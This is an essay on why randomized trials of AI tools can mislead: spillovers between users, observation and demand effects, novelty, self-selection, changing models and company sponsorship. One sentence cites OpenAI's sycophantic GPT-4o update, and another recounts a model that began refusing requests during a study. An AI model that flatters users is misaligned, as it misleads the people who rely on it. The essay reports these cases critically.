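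Two cover-letter experiments by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues provide some support. In one, only some job seekers could use ChatGPT. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a university newsletter, reports that recruiters from Philips, PwC and other large companies in the Netherlands judged the letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more invitations to interview. It had mostly polished standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people, so some applicants' use of AI changed how recruiters read everyone's letters. The estimate of how much this worsens hiring again comes from a model.

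Employers' use of AI can also change who applies. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Those told that AI would do the matching were about a quarter less likely to take part than those told that people would do it or those told nothing. This hurts an employer if good candidates are among those who stay away, and it gives the remaining applicants a small advantage.

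### A product that its users wish nobody had

People can also harm one another outside obvious competitions like hiring, by using a product socially. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it to a student only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would leave for $30 but asked for $50 might miss an offer of $40.

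They then asked about leaving when the other participants at the university were also asked to leave, and finally about all participants taking a break at once.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need to be paid to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need to be paid when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
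| All students, including non-users, would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The drop from $55 to $39 is a network effect, since TikTok is less fun with fewer friends on it. That effect alone would never lead users to pay for TikTok's removal, so they must also expect to suffer if they stay off it while others use it. On average, being the only one without TikTok was $55 worse than having it, and having it was $24 worse than a campus without it, so being the only one without it was $79 worse than a campus without it. Users who wanted a collective break but stayed on the platforms most often gave fear of missing out as their reason.

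Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". The evidence is stronger for a four-week break than for a permanent one. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for those weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side. The students were young Americans, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do.

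The usual estimates of a product's value to consumers take other people's use as given, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The survey that estimated AI's value to Americans at $172 billion a year also took other people's use as given. Its questions correspond to the first row of the table, and the answers would be high even if every user were caught in a collective trap.

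### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

Nobody appears to have asked AI users what they would pay for everyone around them to stop using AI. The closest study is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), whose two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers. The parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Some parents received real subscriptions or money based on their answers.

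Parents would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in AI use among other teenagers. A rise from 20% to 80% increased the amount they would pay by about $11, or more than 60%. In one experiment, the researchers also told a random half of the parents about the fall in exam scores in the Turkish trial. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but would pay as much as before. They were also more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

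In a separate experiment, parents who learned that 80% of teenagers used AI did not rate its quality detectably higher than parents who learned that 40% did. This is evidence against the explanation that AI seems more useful when many people use it. Some parents said they let their child use AI so that the child wouldn't fall behind.

This is good evidence that other people's use raises demand, but weaker evidence of a trap. Saying yes to a ban cost the parents nothing, whereas the students in the social media study put a price on a collective break. About half of those recruited failed a question about how the payments worked and couldn't take part. Parents may also be wrong about what is good for their children, since some AI tutors help pupils learn.

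Researchers could apply the full method to AI by asking students at one university how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month, first on their own and then along with everyone on their course. A collective break might also have a different effect on human contact than the two-week break described earlier, in which participants' friends could still use ChatGPT.

### Colleagues who learn, and colleagues who do less

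Spillovers can also be positive. Suppose half the workers in an office get an AI system. They go from 10 cases a day to 12, and their colleagues pick up enough tips from them to go from 10 to 11. An ordinary trial, which compares the two groups, would show a gain of only one case a day, although the users gained two, because it subtracts their colleagues' gain from theirs. The simplest remedy is to randomize whole offices instead of individual workers.

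Customer-support agents in the Philippines may have learned from colleagues who had the AI tool. The estimated gain was nearly twice as large when the researchers measured it from the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it. Such learning could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two methods. Some benefits, such as shorter meetings, may appear only when the whole team has the AI.

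In a team, AI use that benefits each user individually can also leave everyone worse off. For example, suppose four colleagues share equally in the value of a joint report, and each can add 10 units of value through effort equivalent to losing 2 units. All four work, and each ends up with 40 / 4 − 2 = 8. Then one of them gets an AI system that adds 3 units with no effort. That person does best by letting the AI do the work, because working themselves would add only 7 more units, and their share of those would be 1.75, less than the 2 units they would lose through effort.

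| Who has the AI | Value of the report | Each AI user gets | Each non-user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | – | 8 |
| One person | 33 | 8.25 | 6.25 |
| Everyone | 12 | 3 | – |

A trial that gave the AI to one person in each team would find users 2 units better off than their teammates, but giving it to everyone would leave each person 5 units worse off than before. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) proves, in a more general model, that the shared result can fall sharply even when AI improves each person's contribution only slightly. The proof assumes people care only about their own payoff, but real colleagues may also work out of pride or because a manager is watching.

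### When individual gains add up

Benefits to individual users add up to a benefit to all when one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else. If an AI tutor teaches a pupil fractions, the other pupils know no less. If a doctor using AI cures a patient's infection, other patients are no sicker, and some may avoid catching it. An ordinary trial measures such gains correctly, or underestimates them if they spread to other people.

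The gains cancel out when people compete for a fixed number of places, but in many cases they cancel only partly. In the example at the start, clearer applications might persuade employers to fill two more jobs. If everyone had the AI, 12 of the 100 applicants would then find work, a gain of 2 percentage points rather than the 8 measured in the trial. Even if the number of jobs stayed at 10, the AI could produce a gain by helping employers find the people best suited to the jobs, or a loss by making applicants harder to tell apart.

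The same trial can be reliable for one outcome and misleading for another. A student who learns more statistics with an AI tutor keeps that knowledge however many others use one. But if the university gives its top grade to the best tenth of the class, the student's advantage in grades disappears once everyone has the same tutor. The Kenyan business owners who earned 15% more with an AI adviser may have attracted new customers or taken them from neighboring businesses. Researchers could find out by also recording the neighbors' profits.

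## Observation, novelty, self-selection and changing models

A trial with fair randomization, no dropouts and no spillovers can still give misleading results about ordinary use. Participants know that researchers are studying them, and they know whether they have the AI, which is often new to them. They, or their school or employer, agreed to take part when others refused. By the time anyone reads the results, the company has often replaced the model. These problems need different remedies, some of which conflict with one another.

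### Being watched

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a Western Electric factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils. In the textbook story, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women responded to the attention.

In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) analyzed the original data from the lighting experiments, which scholars thought no longer existed but which they had found in two archives. They concluded that the usual story about the experiments was fiction. The engineers always introduced new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply from Saturday to Monday in those weeks, but it rose just as sharply when the lighting stayed the same. When the engineers paused the experiment in one room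 in 1926, output fell there, but it also fell in two rooms that had left the experiment the year before.

A smaller effect may remain. Output was 3% to 4% higher during experiments, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List adjusted for differences between months in each room.

Two reviews have tried to measure the Hawthorne effect in health research. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to detect it, and 12 of them showed some sign of it. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 15 later studies as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means that people did more of the measured behavior, or did it better, when they knew researchers were studying it.

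| Review | All designs | Randomized trials only |
|---|---|---|
| McCambridge and colleagues | 1.17 (1.06 to 1.30) | 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) |
| Berkhout and colleagues | 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75) | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.19) |

If half of patients would take their medicine unobserved, an odds ratio of 1.06 means that about 51.5% would take it in a study. The larger estimates come mostly from weaker designs. McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect, since the studies covered situations as different as answering a questionnaire and having an observer in the room.

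Even a large effect need not bias a trial. Berkhout and colleagues became interested in the subject after running a trial of posters and leaflets about flu vaccination in French waiting rooms. Vaccination rose by about 3% in both groups, while it fell by 2.4% in the district as a whole. Taking part may have caused the rise, but the two groups could still be compared, and the posters made no detectable difference. In general:

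measured difference = effect of the AI + (effect of attention on the AI group − effect of attention on the control group)

The bracketed term is zero when researchers watch both groups equally. If only the AI group gets training sessions, check-in calls and a helpful contact at the company, the resulting bias usually favors the AI. The patent lawyers with the drafting tool, for example, also received training. A law firm that would buy the training along with the tool may want to know the combined effect. A researcher who wants to know what the tool adds should give the control group equally long training in its existing software and make the same number of calls to both groups.

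Paying equal attention to both groups can still distort the result if it changes how much the AI can help. Suppose clinicians without the AI normally make 20 errors per 100 visits, and the AI prevents half of them. If clinicians are more careful because physicians will grade their notes, they might make only 12 errors without the AI. The trial would then measure a benefit of six errors per 100 visits, when the benefit in ordinary use would be ten. Researchers can reduce this problem by using records that are kept anyway, such as exam results or payroll data.

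### Expecting the AI to help

In a drug trial, the control group can take a dummy pill so that nobody knows who has the real drug, but people who use a chatbot will almost certainly notice it. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore recommend at least hiding group assignments from graders, as both Kenyan clinic studies did. This keeps graders' hopes from affecting the scores, though participants' hopes can still affect them.

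To measure the effect of expectation alone, researchers have told people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles that an AI was supposedly adjusting to suit them. In one experiment, people who thought the AI responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards believed that they had. In another, people rated their performance higher when they thought an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam. Neither belief detectably changed how many puzzles people got wrong.

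Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found a tiny change in performance. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. When they thought an AI was adjusting the pace, they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Practice had a larger effect on speed. Participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

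Participants believed the AI raised their scores far more than it did. On average across estimates made before and after the task, they put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, a gap of 12 or 13 letters. The actual gap was between one and two letters. The researchers had told half of the participants that the AI made people perform worse, but even this group expected it to help. However, people who later said they had doubted the AI sped up as much as those who had believed in it, which makes it less certain that expectation caused the improvement.

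The latest of these experiments used a computer mouse (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*). The researchers told 28 students that AI was correcting their cursor movements, or that a sensor on their wrist was guiding the AI. The students expected to do better in both cases, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse did not detectably change. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

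These were short sessions with an AI that did nothing, so they give only a rough idea of how expectations affect people over a month of using a working chatbot. They suggest that expectations bias participants' judgments of their own performance more than researchers' measurements of it. Gains in exam scores and completed tasks are therefore less prone to this bias than self-reported gains in mood, confidence or time saved.

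It is also debatable whether expectation is a bias. Ordinary users expect AI to help too, and if that makes them try harder, the benefit is real. Paskov and colleagues argue that researchers must choose whether to treat expectation as a distortion or as part of normal use. Someone deciding whether to offer a product can reasonably count this benefit if it lasts. But any claim about what the model itself contributes should exclude it, which requires comparing the product with another that people find equally promising.

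### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, which economists call an *experimenter demand effect*. This usually biases results toward whatever the study seems designed to show. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed estimating the limits of this bias by deliberately hinting to some participants that the researchers want a higher result and to others that they want a lower one. If these hints are stronger than any the study gives by accident, the unbiased result lies between the two groups' results.

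A trial of a mood chatbot could use this method by telling a random half of each group that the researchers expect better moods than usual, and the other half that they expect worse. The average mood scores here are invented:

| What participants hear | With the chatbot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect better moods" | 62 | 57 |
| "We expect worse moods" | 59 | 55 |

Before allowing for chance, the chatbot's benefit is between 2 points (59 − 57) in the least favorable comparison and 7 points (62 − 55) in the most favorable, and demand effects alone can't explain it.

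de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on about 19,000 people online, in 11 standard tasks such as sharing money with a stranger. Hints like those in the table moved behavior by 0.13 SD on average, and by almost nothing in a task that measured unpaid effort. When the researchers instead asked people to do them "a favor", behavior moved by 0.6 SD. Few studies ask so openly, but a company whose staff telephone users every week to ask whether its app is helping may come close.

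A demand effect of 0.13 SD could explain all of the fall in loneliness among people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks (0.10 SD), but less than half of the gain in mental health with Mindsurf (0.29 SD). The comparison is rough, because playing an economic game for a few minutes is quite different from answering questions about one's feelings over several weeks. No AI trial described here has used the method, although it requires only a few extra sentences in the instructions and a larger sample.

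### Novelty, fatigue and learning

A short trial can overstate the benefit of a new AI if people use it eagerly at first and then tire of it, or understate the benefit if they need weeks to learn when to trust it. In the British trial of companion chatbots, the friendlier ones lost most of their lead in users' ratings within a month. In the first Kenyan clinic study, by contrast, the reduction in treatment errors grew after the first month, once the clinics had coached their staff.

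Most researchers don't examine this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials in which software advised people on decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the software repeatedly. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four separate effects, which an invented example of clinicians in the twelfth week of a trial can illustrate:

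| Clinician's access to the AI | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time this week | 80 |
| Every week so far | 74 |
| Every week until this one, when the researchers remove it | 66 |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, 80 − 70 = 10. The *habituation effect* is the change in assisted work caused by earlier use of the AI, 74 − 80 = −6, perhaps because clinicians have started to ignore its alerts. These two effects add up to the *global effect* of having the AI throughout rather than never, 74 − 70 = 4. The *skilling effect* is the change in unassisted work caused by earlier use, 66 − 70 = −4, so these clinicians have lost some skill.

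A one-week trial would probably measure a gain close to ten, more than twice the benefit that remains by week 12. Randomly switching the AI on or off for each patient can also overstate the benefit, because the cases without AI would come from clinicians who have already lost some skill. If part-time use affected them as much as constant use, the trial would measure 74 with AI and 66 without it, a gain of eight, which is twice the true figure.

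Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning some people to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at staggered dates. This design can estimate all four effects, but it may require more people than a simple two-group trial to measure the global effect as precisely. Their mathematics covers fixed software that gives a single recommendation. It doesn't cover chatbots, but they think the same ideas apply to them.

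Researchers who can't use this design can at least report results week by week. If the gains over four weeks are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 SD, the average of 0.25 SD is a poor forecast for the following month. The weekly figures should be intention-to-treat effects, because the effect may seem to grow if bored users drop out of the calculation.

### Who agrees to take part

People who join a trial tend to differ from those who refuse. Berkhout and colleagues note that participants in medical studies are often more interested in the outcome, and that investigators tend to prefer patients who can follow instructions well. Convenience also affects who takes part. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had mostly recruited through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches, and one who wanted to study lawyers used law students instead because lawyers' time cost too much.

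Self-selection can bias results in either direction. Volunteers who are keen on AI may put more effort into using it and gain more than other people would. But the keenest users may decline to take part if they could be assigned to work without it, as happened in METR's second trial.

Schools and firms also select themselves into trials. Medly, for example, paid for the trial of its AI tutor and put the researchers in touch with schools that were already using it. Randomly assigning pupils within those schools gives a fair estimate of the tutor's effect there, but little evidence of its effect in schools that had looked at Medly and decided against it.

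In a hypothetical district of 100 schools, 20 would volunteer for a trial of an AI tutor. The tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD in those 20, because their teachers are keen and their computers work, and by 0.05 SD in the other 80. A trial among the volunteers would correctly find an effect of 0.30 SD, but the average effect of giving the tutor to every school would be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 SD. Repeating the trial in the same 20 schools would make researchers more confident in the 0.30 estimate but would not bring it closer to 0.10.

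Hunt Allcott (2015) studied a programme that sent American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Results from the early sites overstated the effect the programme had when it expanded. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas had been more likely to adopt it, and their customers responded more strongly. AI companies that start with their most enthusiastic customers should expect similarly inflated results, although nobody has yet measured the size of this bias for AI.

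The best remedy for self-selection is to draw schools or firms at random from a full list and pay the reluctant ones enough to join. Where that is too expensive, researchers can report how many they approached and how many refused, and compare the past results of those that joined with those that refused. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using phased rollouts. If an employer introduces an AI to all its offices in random order, the trial will include offices that would never have volunteered.

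### Models that change before the results appear

A model can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. One of the experts described a model that began refusing requests during a cybersecurity study. Its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone switches on the same day, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version before others, it is no longer clear what the AI group received.

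One remedy the experts proposed is for companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but if the trial takes a year, participants end up using a model that the public no longer uses. Researchers can instead give participants whatever version is current and record when it changes. This second approach is often better for a school buying a subscription, because the product it gets will change too.

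Results also become outdated as users gain skill and control groups get better tools. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem: if each new AI only slightly outperforms what people already use, every trial may show a small gain even though the total change over several years is large. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, record experienced researchers' concerns but don't measure how much any result has changed over time. Of the 16 studies discussed, seven concerned possible misuse of AI, and only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company.

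More students are tempted to delegate their work when models are better, so an old trial doesn't necessarily understate how much a current model would benefit people.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, the report on the Medly trial, proposes short trials that teachers run themselves and repeat as the product changes. In the Medly trial, a website assigned the pupils at random and analyzed the scores, so the teachers needed no statistical training. Pupils in the AI group had a half-hour activity each week for four weeks. The report treats the result of such a trial as provisional and calls for repeating the trial in other schools and with later versions of the product.

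Combining trials makes the estimate more precise. Medly's estimated gain was 0.33 SD, plus or minus 0.15. Four trials of that size would reduce the margin to about 0.075 if the effect were the same in each. But they would not remove an error that all four shared, such as recruiting only schools that already liked the product. Repeating four-week trials keeps the results up to date but makes novelty a bigger problem, because it could explain part of the gain over such a short period. Keeping some classes in the trial for a full year while starting new four-week trials would help with both problems.

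The report also separates the parts of an AI tutor by how fast they change. The model and the interface may change within months. Functions such as adaptive practice and feedback last longer, and the teaching aim, such as getting pupils to recall what they have learned, lasts longer still. If a trial records only the product's name, later readers cannot tell which of these parts produced the effect.

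A finding is more likely to hold for later models if it wasn't caused by a weakness of the model tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that ChatGPT had wasted novice programmers' time with faulty code in 2023, and a model that writes better code would remove that problem. But pupils who copy answers without thinking will learn little from them however good the model is. Estimates of how much time AI saves will probably go out of date fastest, because they depend directly on what the model can do.

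A finding needs to be repeated even when it has a plausible explanation. The gap between what students can do with AI and what they can do without it has appeared in trials of GPT-4 in Turkey, later chatbots in Vermont and, in a milder form, Google's LearnLM in Britain. Together, these trials are better evidence that the gap will persist than a single trial of any size. The finding that weaker businesses lost money with an AI adviser comes from one trial of GPT-4 in Kenya, and it would be worth repeating with a current model before anyone relies on it.

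## Whether AI companies should run these trials

An AI company can hold its model fixed for a year or withhold a new feature from randomly chosen users, but outside researchers can do these things only if the company agrees. However, AI companies profit from favorable results, choose what to measure and can keep unfavorable results private. Most of their users have also never knowingly agreed to take part in research.

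### What only a company can do

Independent trials are usually small. Contractor and Reyes describe trials with 69 young programmers, 77 dental students and 125 medical students, among others. With 69 people in two equal groups, the confidence interval typically extends about 0.47 SD on either side of the estimate. A company that randomized a million users could reduce that to 0.004 SD. Large samples matter most for rare outcomes. If one user in 1,000 has a serious mental health crisis in a given period, detecting a 10% change in that rate takes about 1.5 million people in each group.

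A company can also withhold a new feature for months from a random group of users, which software engineers call a *holdout*. Suppose it gives a memory feature to all but 0.1% of its 100 million users. The other 100,000 make a very good control group, and if the feature raises usage by 5%, withholding it from them reduces the company's total usage by only about 0.005%.

The company can also see from its logs who used the feature and how, while outsiders often have to rely on what participants tell them. But logs don't show whether a user passed an exam or made up with a friend, so the company would still need surveys or outside records.

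Company trials can also be defended on ethical grounds, because a company that gives an update to everyone changes people's lives whether or not it measures the effect. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, argued in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that people suffer from an "A/B illusion" in which they worry about the experiment and overlook the alternative of imposing an untested practice on everybody. For example, a longer trial that measured how users fared might have exposed fewer people to OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

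This argument covers changes that a company would honestly consider releasing. It doesn't justify making a product worse for some users to see what happens to them.

### Facebook's experiment on mood

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed for a week. It hid some posts with positive words from one group, some posts with negative words from another, and random posts from control groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, a change of about one word in a thousand.

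The effect was small, but many users were angry that Facebook had tried to alter their mood without telling them. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where some of the research team worked, said its ethics board had not needed to review the study because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal's editors published an expression of concern that users had not given informed consent or been able to opt out.

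Kramer, who worked at Facebook, explained that the company had wanted to check the common worry that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel left out. That is a reasonable question about users' welfare, but measuring the tone of users' own posts was a poor way to answer it, because people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different.

Facebook also had no practical need to skip consent. If it had asked all of its users, about 845 million at the time, and only 1% had agreed, it would have had more than 8 million volunteers, 12 times as many people as it used. Volunteers may differ from other users, but medical researchers accept that limitation in their trials.

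An unfortunate lesson for companies was that publishing caused the trouble. Facebook ran many other tests on its users without telling anyone, and those tests drew far less criticism.

### Why people object to a comparison

Some of the anger at such experiments may be a reaction to the comparison itself and have little to do with consent. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director might print the steps on doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one method or the other and then adopt whichever saves more lives. Participants generally thought badges alone or posters alone were fine but rated the comparison as less appropriate.

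Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) offered a different explanation in *The minimum mean paradox*. Suppose 20 people out of 100 object to badges and a different 20 object to posters. Each policy then has 80% approval. An experiment comparing them uses both, so all 40 may object to it, although none of them minds experiments as such. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people judge both policies and the experiment. Some people still rejected the experiment while accepting both policies, so this explanation can't account for all of the aversion.

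A company therefore shouldn't abandon a useful trial just because it expects complaints. But these findings don't justify Facebook's experiment. Meyer and colleagues studied objections to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies, and few users would have accepted a policy of hiding their friends' good news. A company planning an AI trial can check whether it meets this condition by asking whether users would accept each version if they all got it.

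How much consent a trial needs should also depend on what it does to people. If a company compares two reasonable layouts for a study app and looks only at its ordinary logs, a clear public notice and a way to opt out may be enough. But it should get a person's informed consent before linking their private chats to their medical records or deliberately varying how attached they become to a chatbot. Accepting the terms of service doesn't count as informed consent, because hardly anyone reads them and people who refuse them can't use the product.

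### The study Meta stopped

The suspicion that companies bury bad results gained support in November 2025. Horwitz's Reuters article *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* described documents from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation experiment called Project Mercury. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings also say that Meta ended the project without publishing it and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the result. One employee compared withholding the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

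Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer. The filings come from the company's opponents, who chose what to quote.

The objection to the method has some merit, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it. Every deactivation experiment has this weakness. It is a reason to interpret the result cautiously or design a better study, but not a reason to withhold the result, which the public learned of through a lawsuit.

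Meta also took part in a similar experiment that did become public. In 2020, as part of a joint project, Meta and outside academics ran trials in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, the team registered its plans in advance, and Meta had agreed not to make publication depend on the findings. The team published its finding that people felt slightly better without Facebook.

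The contrast suggests that the agreement about publication matters more than whether a company is involved. Even so, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in a 2023 *Science* article of that name. He thought the research was trustworthy but did not consider it a model for future collaborations, partly because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

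The lawsuit may also discourage companies from measuring harm at all, because a company that never runs a deactivation experiment has no embarrassing result for a court to unseal. Public criticism alone can't correct this, because it is aimed at the companies that did measure harm.

### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Drug companies have sponsored trials of their own products for decades, and researchers have compared the results with those of other studies. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined these comparisons in a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies were favorable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be.

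Companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, which could explain part of the gap without any bias. The review found that the sponsored studies were no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how they randomized, so someone who reads a single sponsored paper carefully may find nothing wrong with it.

A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its product with a weak alternative. *Why olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the sponsored studies, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug, though the drugs can't all be better than each other. An AI company could do the same by comparing its tutor with a static web page when schools are choosing between the AI and a human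 tutor.

A company can also bias the evidence by publishing only its successful trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) could measure this because American regulators had records of every trial, published or not.

| Regulators' verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
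|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the published papers would have found that 94% of the trials were positive. The true figure was 51%.

Nobody can draw up such a table for AI, because no regulator holds a list of the trials that companies have run. Companies have published some disappointing results. OpenAI disclosed that its study mode brought no detectable gain in neuroscience, and the Google-funded patent trial found no average gain in skill among junior lawyers. These examples don't show how often companies withhold such results.

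### Who controls the trial

Companies have taken very different parts in the trials of AI described so far:

| Trial | The company's part | Safeguards and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First study at Penda's clinics | OpenAI funded it and some of its staff co-wrote the paper | Outside physicians graded records without knowing who had the AI |
| Mathematics tutoring on Eedi | Google supplied the model, and its staff wrote the paper with Eedi's | A committee at Google DeepMind reviewed the ethics |
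| Estonia's national trial | OpenAI supplies the app and helps design the measures | A university leads the research |
| Two-week break from AI | OpenAI gave a grant towards payments to participants | OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish |

Company staff bring technical knowledge, and the Penda and Eedi studies might not have happened without OpenAI and Google. But journals usually require every author to approve the final text, so employees who are co-authors can at least delay a paper their employer dislikes. They can also influence a study before it starts by helping to choose what it measures. At Penda, the AI looked better when judged by clinicians' errors than by patients' recovery.

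In the Eedi trial, every pupil gave informed consent, and the researchers told them that their tutors might rely on AI. That is far more than participants in an A/B test get. However, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the ethics review came from the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee at Google DeepMind, whose model was being tested. The members may have been scrupulous, but a committee at a university or hospital would have had less reason to want the study to go ahead.

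A fully independent team avoids these problems but gets less access. The Stanford researchers who ran the two-week break couldn't have randomized a feature inside ChatGPT. METR saw Anthropic's internal data but couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

### Estonia's national trial

Estonia is trying to combine a company's access to users with a university's independence. Its AI Leap programme provides nearly all upper secondary schools with an app based on ChatGPT that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that the pilot year cost €4 million, with the education ministry and private partners each paying half. The University of Tartu, working with Stanford and OpenAI, is running a randomized trial that combines standardized tests with students' chat logs.

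The trial has no published results on learning yet. According to Apolitical's case study, findings were expected later in 2026. Slides from the programme's foundation (TI-hüpe, 2026) schedule interim results for the 2026/27 school year and full results for 2027/28.

The slides do show that the foundation had invited 19,674 students to open an account by May 2026. Of these, 12,417 had opened one, and 5,705 (29% of those invited) used the app that month. In a survey of 182 students, average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Some complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Students have often misjudged how much AI helps them learn, so these complaints don't show that the app fails to teach.

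Low use makes a benefit harder to detect. If the app raises scores by 0.20 SD among the 29% who use it and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is about 0.06 SD. According to the slides, the study has more than 9,000 students. If the researchers assigned them individually to two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.04 SD on either side of the estimate, and the trial would probably detect the gain. If they assigned whole schools, with about 58 students in each and an intraclass correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1, the interval would extend about 0.11 SD on either side and could easily include zero. Adjusting for earlier test scores would narrow the interval.

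Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what the control group gets, so it is also unclear what the app is being compared with. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial involving roughly 20,000 students, which is about the number with access to the app. Estonia covered the whole country from the start so that every student would have the same access, which leaves little room for a control group without the app. The researchers could still randomize encouragement to use the app, or different versions of it, but comparing versions would not show whether students were better off with the app than without it. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial chatbots for schoolwork, so even a group without the app would have used plenty of AI.

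Under the agreement, the technology companies may not train their models on students' data and must store it in agreed data centers, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. It is less clear whether anyone could block an unfavorable paper, because neither OpenAI's announcement of the research nor Apolitical's case study names anyone with that power. The university also has some stake in the results, since its researchers helped build the app.

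### A company's own measures of learning

OpenAI is using the Estonian study to test the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with Tartu and Stanford. The software finds "learning moments" in students' chats, grades them against teaching principles, and tracks how each student's persistence and planning change over time. It can also give students standard tests of memory and critical thinking inside ChatGPT and include exam scores when schools supply them. OpenAI wants to measure more than test scores because a gain in short-term recall may come with a loss of motivation.

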